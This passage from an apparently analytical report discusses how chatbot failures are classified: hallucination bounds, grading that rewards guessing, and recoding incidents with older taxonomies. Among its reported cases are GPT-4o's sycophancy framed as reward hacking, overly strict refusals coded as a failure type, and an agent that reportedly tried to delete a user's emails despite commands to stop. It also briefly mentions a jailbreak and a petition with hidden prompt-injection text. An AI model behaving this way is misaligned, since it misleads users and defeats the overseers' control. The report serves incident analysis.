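Incorrect content occurred in 91 conversations, and skipped steps occurred in 484. A scheme that recorded only incorrect content would have missed at least 393 of the conversations with a skipped step.

The last two rows of the table describe failures of timing. A chatbot's full solution to a homework problem may be correct, but the teacher may have wanted the student to try first. Correcting one of these failures can make the other more common. Liu and colleagues tested additional instructions on ten of the chatbots with 200 college students. The instructions reduced the average number of targeted failures per conversation from 1.41 to 0.49 and nearly eliminated excessive guidance, but answers that came too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. Engineers face a similar trade-off when they make a spam filter stricter, but they can count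 both errors against known labels, whereas the right moment to give an answer differs between students.

The 53.8% figure depends heavily on a few teachers' instructions, because the five busiest chatbots accounted for 56.4% of the conversations, so it is not a general failure rate for educational chatbots. A language model assigned most of the labels. It agreed well with the researchers' consensus on 45 conversations (a kappa of 0.85), but the researchers had used the same conversations to refine the codebook. The labels don't measure severity, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether students learned less when a chatbot skipped a step.

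### Answers that depend on earlier turns

One task by Ye and colleagues begins with a user complaining about cat hair on the couch. More than 40 turns later, after talk of skincare and television, the user asks for ten long-blooming flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats. An answer that recommends lilies might contain no false sentences and would be good advice for someone without a cat, so a coder who saw only the last question and its answer would not notice the error.

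A chatbot's own earlier replies can also cause errors. In another group of tasks, users repeatedly revised prices and other details, then asked for the final version. Seventeen models averaged 61% of the credit with their own earlier replies in the conversation, and 75% when the researchers removed those replies and kept only the user's messages. Some of what the models had written had evidently misled them. On tasks like the one with the cat, however, removing the replies lowered the average slightly, from 44% to 41%.

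The tasks cover six mechanisms that Ye and colleagues derived from failures of a large Chinese chatbot:

- forgetting a detail that the user mentioned early and in passing;
- breaking instructions that accumulated or changed during the conversation;
- using an outdated value after several revisions;
- choosing the wrong item from a set of similar ones;
- acting before the agreed conditions are met;
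- misunderstanding what a word such as "it" refers to.

To measure how many problems the six mechanisms account for, the team used a language model to help label another 1,875 conversations. They found a substantive problem in 1,354, and the six mechanisms accounted for 643 of those (47.5%). The rest were mainly hallucinations, tool failures, poor knowledge of a field, and refusal or safety problems.

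The audit is good evidence that many failures depend on the course of a conversation, but it can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use. The team sampled only conversations that a filter had marked as likely to be problematic, and recorded only the most severe failure in each. The 47.5% can also include failures that involve a false statement, such as a chatbot using an outdated price, so it isn't the share of failures without one.

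### Tasks without a clear boundary

Potts and Sudhof studied conversations in 52 main domains, including creative writing, translation and software development. This wide range makes it hard to say which inputs differ from those the developer prepared for. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, describes a type of failure in which an unfamiliar question gets a coherent answer that belongs to the wrong field.

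When an operator restricts a chatbot's task, the chatbot may fail by going outside the restriction or by applying it too strictly. Liu and colleagues code these failures separately, as drifting off the task and refusing too much. If an airline's chatbot refuses to discuss whether a passenger can fly with a broken leg, a coder needs the airline's instructions to decide whether the refusal was an error.

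### Failures that users do not point out

Potts and Sudhof examined 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, a public collection. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified 63% of them as containing a failure. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12%, the user's reaction made the failure visible, and the other 9% were mixed. Common types of failure included silent mismatches, confident wrong answers that the user accepted, and conversations that the user abruptly abandoned.

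The 79% share of failures without an overt reaction is partly due to short conversations. In 63% of conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object to the answer. Among longer conversations, the share fell to 50%, which is still large enough to make complaints a poor guide to how often chatbots fail.

The labels also need some caution because Claude Opus 4.6 assigned them using short reports of signs that three language models had detected, not the full conversations. The researchers chose this method because it produced the best agreement with a second model, GPT-5.4. But both models received the same reports, so some of that agreement came from the shared input.

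The researchers gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures would still have been invisible. The improvement is probably real, but Claude Opus 4.6 was judging its own answers and those of models about as capable as itself, so it could have missed errors it would also have made. Some faults became more common. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four, gave more than the user had asked for in 27.9% of its answers, compared with 17.2% of the originals. That would not be a failure on a test of factual accuracy.

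### The link between generating and classifying

Despite these differences, classification errors explain much about false statements in generated text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the yes-or-no question of whether a given text is a valid answer. A model that produces only valid answers must in effect be able to answer that question for every candidate, so generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

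They make this precise by using the language model itself as a classifier. It accepts an answer as valid if it gives that answer a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any prompt. The test set is half valid answers and half randomly chosen errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (V ÷ E) − δ

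V is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

Birthdays make a convenient example. Each person has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. Suppose the model misclassifies 12% of the test set and δ is 1%:

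| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| 2 × misclassification rate | 24% |
| V ÷ E = 2 ÷ 364 | about 0.5% |
| δ | 1% |
| Lowest possible error rate | about 22.5% |

The bound follows from the two ways the classifier can be wrong. If it accepts a wrong answer, the model has given that answer a probability above the threshold and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects many valid answers, a large share of the training text lies below the threshold. In a calibrated model, about the same share of the output also lies below it. There are too few valid answers to account for much of that output, so most of it is errors. The bound doubles the misclassification rate because the test set is half valid answers and half errors.

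The result requires error-free training data and applies to a base model, one that has not yet been fine-tuned. Kalai and colleagues expect the mistakes in real training data to raise the error rate. The bound is useful only if V ÷ E and δ are small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ usually is, because the standard training method could otherwise improve the model simply by rescaling its probabilities.

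For facts that follow no pattern, the training data also provides an estimate of the error rate. If 20% of the examples state a birthday that appears only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result extends one in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include prompts or the answer "I don't know". The formal version subtracts a correction that shrinks as the data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum in this example is about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with one million.

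Treating generation as classification also helps separate the causes of false statements. Any model will have difficulty learning a birthday that appears only once in the data. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, reliably answers such questions correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute this error to a poor model, not to missing facts. Distribution shift can also contribute, as when some models wrongly answer an unusual question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

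### Why grading rewards guessing

Fine-tuning can make a model less calibrated, so the bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered only from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that hallucination persists because of how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance.

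If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is 30% sure of an answer averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead lost the model one point, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would score better. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such penalties in the test instructions. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

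OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of short factual questions that avoids part of this problem, because it separates wrong answers from questions the model did not attempt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses it to compare two of the company's older models:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

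A ranking by correct answers would put o4-mini first, although it was wrong almost three times as often as the other model. Such a ranking can therefore reward guessing, but the comparison does not show that it caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differ in other ways. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, which benefits if people blame the tests for part of the problem.

### Which failures the bound covers

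The bound covers failures that a grader can identify from the prompt and the answer alone, and false statements are the clearest case. In principle, it could also cover other failures, such as skipped steps, the most common failure in the classroom study. If someone defined a skipped step as an error and included the teacher's instructions in the prompt, a grader could answer yes or no to whether the answer contained that error.

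However, tasks with many acceptable answers weaken the bound. If the birthday questions were mixed with a single request that had 200 acceptable answers, V ÷ E would rise to 200 ÷ 364, or about 55%. Subtracting that from 24% gives a negative number, so the bound would no longer guarantee any errors.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like a wholly invented one. The bound also leaves out errors that depend on something outside the conversation. For example, a user might ask about phones, meaning landlines, and get an answer about mobiles.

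The bound only partly covers sycophancy, because a chatbot can approve of a user's conduct without stating anything false. Counting flattery as an error would also violate the requirement that training data be error-free, since ordinary writing contains plenty of flattery. Errors of tone and timing are also hard to fit to the bound, because graders first have to agree on what a good answer would have been.

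A coder can treat a false claim much like a wrong label and check it against a reliable reference. For an omission, a badly timed answer or an unsuitable tone, the record should name the standard that the chatbot failed to meet, such as the operator's instructions, a published policy or a professional guideline. Without a named standard, two careful coders could read the same transcript and disagree about whether anything went wrong.

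## Recoding language-model incidents with taxonomies for classifiers and self-driving cars

A good taxonomy can still be useful for later systems, because they may fail in ways similar to the systems it was made for. Labels made for classifiers and self-driving cars are therefore worth trying on chatbot incidents before anyone adds new ones. If an older label describes an incident well, a new one may only make the statistics harder to compare.

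### The older schemes

Pittaras and McGregor posted Goals, Methods, and Failures on 14 November 2022, 16 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their pilot covered 41 incidents, about 12% of the AI Incident Database at the time. Annotators have coded more since then. In the totals on the database's *GMF* page, the most frequent goal is autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, followed by face recognition with 24. Chatbots have 18. The four most frequent known technologies, led by visual object detection with 74 incidents, are mainly used to analyse images. The most frequent known technical failure is generalization failure, with 68 incidents. The term normally means that a system works well on data like its training data but badly on other data.

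Two other schemes cover machine learning in general. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, list 11 intentional failures, in which somebody attacks the system, and 6 unintentional ones. The team, from Microsoft and Harvard, wanted to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. The second scheme, which the first Georgetown taxonomy used to code Tay, divides problems into specification, robustness and assurance. It comes from a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini on DeepMind's safety research blog, according to Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The Georgetown centre, CSET, also groups AI safety problems this way.

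Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, used 48 reports on a single self-driving car accident to build a taxonomy that sorts causes into five domains: structural, organizational, technological, epistemic and cultural. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept switching its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and after each switch it could no longer use her earlier movements to predict her path. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but by design it then delayed any emergency action for one second to rule out a false alarm. The operator had looked away from the road for about a third of the drive. Uber had no dedicated safety manager for its tests, and staff could not stop the tests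 if they saw a danger.

Much of this went wrong without any part breaking down. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards of this kind. In its terms, a functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system's specification or performance, and a triggering condition is the specific circumstances that expose that weakness. In the Uber crash, the triggering condition could be a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The functional insufficiency could be software that assigned no goal to such pedestrians and so had trouble predicting their paths.

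ISO 21448 covers misuse that manufacturers can reasonably foresee, such as a driver not paying attention while using an assistance system. It excludes faults and cyberattacks, which other standards cover. It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it calls feature abuse.

### Eight incidents under the older labels

The table below recodes one incident for each of the eight chatbot mechanisms. An old label fits if its definition describes how the incident happened and suggests a sensible repair. It fits loosely if it describes only part of the process or also covers much else. It doesn't fit if a coder would have to stretch its meaning or if the scheme excludes such cases. For Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), the comparison uses only the most frequent labels, because annotators can always add a rare label for a difficult case.

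| Incident | Chatbot code | Best older label | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Varghese*, the court case that ChatGPT invented | Hallucination | Misinformation generation hazard (GMF) | Loose fit | Describes the false output, and would also cover text copied from a bad source |
| Google's advice to put glue on pizza | Source-grounding failure | Functional insufficiency and triggering condition (ISO 21448) | Loose fit | Separates the joke from the system's failure to recognise it, but has no term for the step that failed |
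| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Sycophancy | Reward hacking (Siva Kumar and colleagues) | Fit | The model learned to win approval, which was only part of what OpenAI wanted |
| Adam Raine's conversations | Unknown; safeguard erosion is a candidate | Distributional shifts (Siva Kumar and colleagues) | Loose fit | Long conversations may differ from the tests, but here the conversation itself creates the new conditions |
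| Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | Persona breakdown (potential) | Generalization failure (GMF) | No fit | Would apply to almost any strange reply and has nothing to do with character |
| Chevrolet dealer's chatbot | Jailbreak (potential) | Reprogramming (Siva Kumar and colleagues) | Fit | A crafted message diverted the system from its creator's purpose |
| Petition with hidden instructions for Galileu (Incident 1497) | Prompt injection, attempted | Reprogramming (Siva Kumar and colleagues) | Loose fit | Assumes that the attacker sends the query, whereas here the instructions were in a document |
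| Phishing sites allegedly made with Gemini (Incident 1534) | Malicious use (alleged) | Feature abuse (ISO 21448) | No fit | The standard mentions this kind of use only to exclude it |

Two of the eight incidents fit the older taxonomies, four fit loosely and two don't fit. Other coders might rate the fit of one or two differently, particularly because several of the chatbot codes are uncertain. For example, the Raine row compares the old label with the erosion of safeguards that OpenAI has described in general, but nobody has established that this erosion occurred in Adam Raine's case.

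### What the security labels get right

The two labels that fit well both come from the list by Siva Kumar and colleagues, and neither describes an ordinary classification error. They define reward hacking as a mismatch between a system's stated reward and its true one. The label suits the GPT-4o update because the definition refers to reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train chatbots on scores. A coder should still mark it "potential", since OpenAI was tentative about how much each training change had contributed. The label would be harder to apply to a single conversation, such as one of Michael Lines's chats with GPT-4o, because a transcript doesn't show what the training rewarded, so sycophancy is still a useful code for individual conversations.

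"Reprogramming" is easier to apply than "jailbreak" because Siva Kumar and colleagues' definition doesn't require a safeguard, only a task that departs from what the creator intended. In their example, researchers used crafted inputs to make an image classifier count squares. The Chevrolet incident meets the definition whether or not the dealer had told the chatbot anything about prices, so a coder can apply the label without seeing the system instructions. However, the label doesn't show whether a safeguard failed or the dealer never set one up.

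Two old labels each describe part of prompt injection. Reprogramming describes the aim, which is to give the system a new task. Adversarial examples in the physical domain, such as 3D-printed eyewear that fools a face recognition system, describes the route. The attacker places something where the system will process it, as someone did with the hidden text in the petition. But an attacker can use planted text to give a language model instructions, whereas eyewear can only change what a system recognises.

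Siva Kumar and colleagues also list a chatbot, Tay, as an example of poisoning, an attack that contaminates a system's training, because Tay learned from some of its conversations with users. This code is more helpful than the three Georgetown codes, since an engineer would at least know to inspect what the system learns from its users. It should also be marked "potential", because Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked.

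The division into specification, robustness and assurance does worse on newer incidents, for the same reason as with Tay. The GPT-4o update would receive at least two of the three codes: specification, because the reward didn't match what OpenAI wanted, and assurance, because the release tests didn't measure sycophancy. These categories are useful for planning research but too broad for finding similar incidents in a database.

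### The trouble with generalization failure

Sidhu and colleagues warn that a taxonomy based on methods or technology and designed before transformers (the type of network behind most language models) would now put most incidents under "other". The failure causes in GMF have the opposite problem. A coder can defend "generalization failure" for almost anything a chatbot does wrong, so very little would end up under "other".

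When a classifier's error is labelled a failure to generalise, engineers can check the label. If a spam filter does much worse on unfamiliar emails, training it on such emails will probably help. With a general-purpose chatbot, it is often unclear which requests count as unfamiliar. One could reasonably argue that ChatGPT failed to generalise from real citations when it invented *Varghese*, that Google's system failed to generalise from serious recipes to a joke, and that Bing's chatbot failed to generalise its polite behaviour to a long session. But an engineer would learn little from these descriptions. Each incident needs a different repair, and training on more varied data would be a poor choice for at least the Google incident.

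Another common GMF label has a similar problem. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The AI Incident Database attributes these remarks to "distributional bias". Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller information could show something more specific, such as whether the instructions for human raters had led to biased feedback. Those instructions would be much easier to correct than a bias somewhere in the training data.

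The older, broad labels can hide differences even between accidents involving vehicles, the systems they were made for. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues in which two accidents involved the same vehicle and similar harm. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign, but a taxonomy without enough context could code both as collisions caused by distribution shift.

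GMF can improve because Pittaras and McGregor chose open tagging, which lets annotators add a label when they need one. This is probably how "misinformation generation hazard" entered the scheme. It is now the fifth most frequent known failure, with 36 incidents. Only 18 incidents have "chatbot" as a known goal, so at least half of the 36 don't have that goal. The label therefore describes a kind of harm that different systems can cause, and it doesn't separate invented text from copied text.

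New labels for sycophancy and safeguard erosion would be just as easy to add, but they would make counts harder to compare over time. If annotators create a label in 2026 and don't return to older records, the mechanism will seem to have appeared in 2026. An open scheme should therefore record the date of each new label and which earlier incidents annotators have checked for it.

### Adding triggering conditions to chatbot records

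The most useful idea in the vehicle standard is the separation of a weakness from the circumstances that expose it. Engineers developed it for systems that depend on sensors, but it works for several chatbot incidents:

| Incident | Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Glue on pizza | A joke on the web matches the question closely | The system doesn't recognise the joke |
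| *Varghese* | A lawyer asks for decisions that may not exist | The model writes a plausible citation and doesn't admit that it knows of none |
| GPT-4o's flattery | The user states a belief or wants approval | The model agrees without good reason |
| Bing's chatbot, as Microsoft explained it | A session of 15 or more questions, or the user's tone | The model loses track of the question or reflects the tone |

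A transcript or news report often shows the triggering condition, but the insufficiency is inside the product and takes more evidence to identify. In Incident 1556, the trading bot received a Morse code prompt, according to the record's title, but the mechanism is unknown. A database with only a mechanism field has no place for the prompt, which is the only technical detail in the report. With a second field, a coder could enter the prompt as the reported condition, and engineers could search for other incidents involving encoded text.

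The separation also makes it easier to judge a repair. When Google limited satire and user-written posts in AI Overviews, it made the triggering condition less common. The system might still have failed to recognise a joke that got through, so recording the problem as solved would be premature.

According to ISO (2022), manufacturers can deliberately introduce potential triggering conditions during testing. An investigator uses the same method to test for sycophancy by rerunning a conversation without the user's stated belief.

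The idea has limits. A car manufacturer can specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a driving system may operate, then look for triggering conditions within those bounds, but the possible inputs of a general-purpose chatbot have no comparable boundary. The triggering condition can also be hard to state. If safeguards weaken over 900 messages, the condition may be the whole conversation, and recording it as "long conversation" would add little to the mechanism code. For the phishing sites, it isn't clear that the system had any insufficiency.

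The vehicle perspective can also reveal a gap in the chatbot codes. When a chatbot declines a request, coders tend to assume that a safeguard worked. But *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a small test of language models that control cars, with a sample of 30, treats a refusal as a potential hazard. It does the same for sideways manoeuvres when the driver asked only for forward motion, and for very long delays. None of the eight mechanisms covers a correct answer that arrives too late.

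### Where the user belongs

People have only a few narrow roles in the older schemes. In the list by Siva Kumar and colleagues, anyone who deliberately contributes to a failure is an attacker, and the categories of unintentional failure don't cover the user's part. In ISO 21448, the person is mainly a driver, who may be inattentive or confused about what the system is doing.

ISO's example of an inattentive driver is a good model for some chatbot incidents. In the example, a driving assistant has a camera that monitors the driver, and harm occurs only if the assistant chooses a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and the camera system misses the inattention. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had a role similar to the driver's. A coder who followed the standard would list their failure to check ChatGPT's cases, along with two weaknesses in the system, which were that ChatGPT invented the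 cases and that nothing in the process caught the lawyers' failure to check them. This is fairer than a code for improper use alone, although it leaves open how much checking a chatbot's maker should provide for a professional user.

Sycophancy fits these roles badly. A man who tells a chatbot that he has discovered a new branch of mathematics isn't attacking it, and he may be reading its answers very closely. His belief can be the triggering condition for the first answer, but that answer may make him more confident and his next message more extreme. After three weeks, the chatbot has helped create the conditions under which it fails. A triggering condition can describe any single step, but the older schemes have no field for how the user and the chatbot influence each other.

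The taxonomies do take some account of interaction. Macrae treats technology as part of a larger social system, and the Uber operator's inattention is one of many human factors in his analysis. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) also applies the framework to AI in healthcare. The framework would be useful for coding contributing factors such as OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts. However, Macrae worked from a federal accident investigation, company reviews and interviews with staff. A coder with two newspaper articles about a chatbot could rarely fill in the organizational or cultural domains without guessing.

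For conversations, a short timeline with the relevant quotations would be more informative than one more category for user behaviour.

### Testing the chatbot codes on agents

The chatbot codes may already be too narrow for agents. In Incident 1542, listed in Atherton's roundup, an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, Meta AI's alignment director, despite commands to stop. The incident's title mentions no false statement, flattery or attacker, and coding it as safeguard erosion would require evidence that the agent had obeyed such commands earlier. The framework by Ezell and colleagues has more categories that could apply. It divides causes into system factors, such as training and the code around the model; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the available information; and cognitive errors, which are visible mistakes in observation, understanding,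 decision-making or action. The term "cognitive" doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person. The agent may have missed the commands (observation), misinterpreted them (understanding) or given priority to its original task (decision-making). If it had access to more tools than the task required, that would be a contextual factor. Without the logs, a coder can't tell which of these applied and should record the mechanism as "unknown".

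The framework also includes prompt injection and training that rewards human approval, so the chatbot codes remain useful, but it places them in a longer chain of events. In Incident 1471, an internal agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that allegedly exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees. If the agent invented the advice, hallucination could be the right code, but the exposure presumably also depended on what people did with the advice and who could open the data. To separate these steps, investigators need the agent's inputs and outputs, any written reasoning, the permissions of its tools and a history of changes to the system. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep such records and share them with investigators on request, but caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. They also concede that system and contextual factors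 can overlap. For a public database, the practical solution is to keep the chatbot codes where they apply and add a field for the step at which the agent went wrong, with "unknown" as an option.
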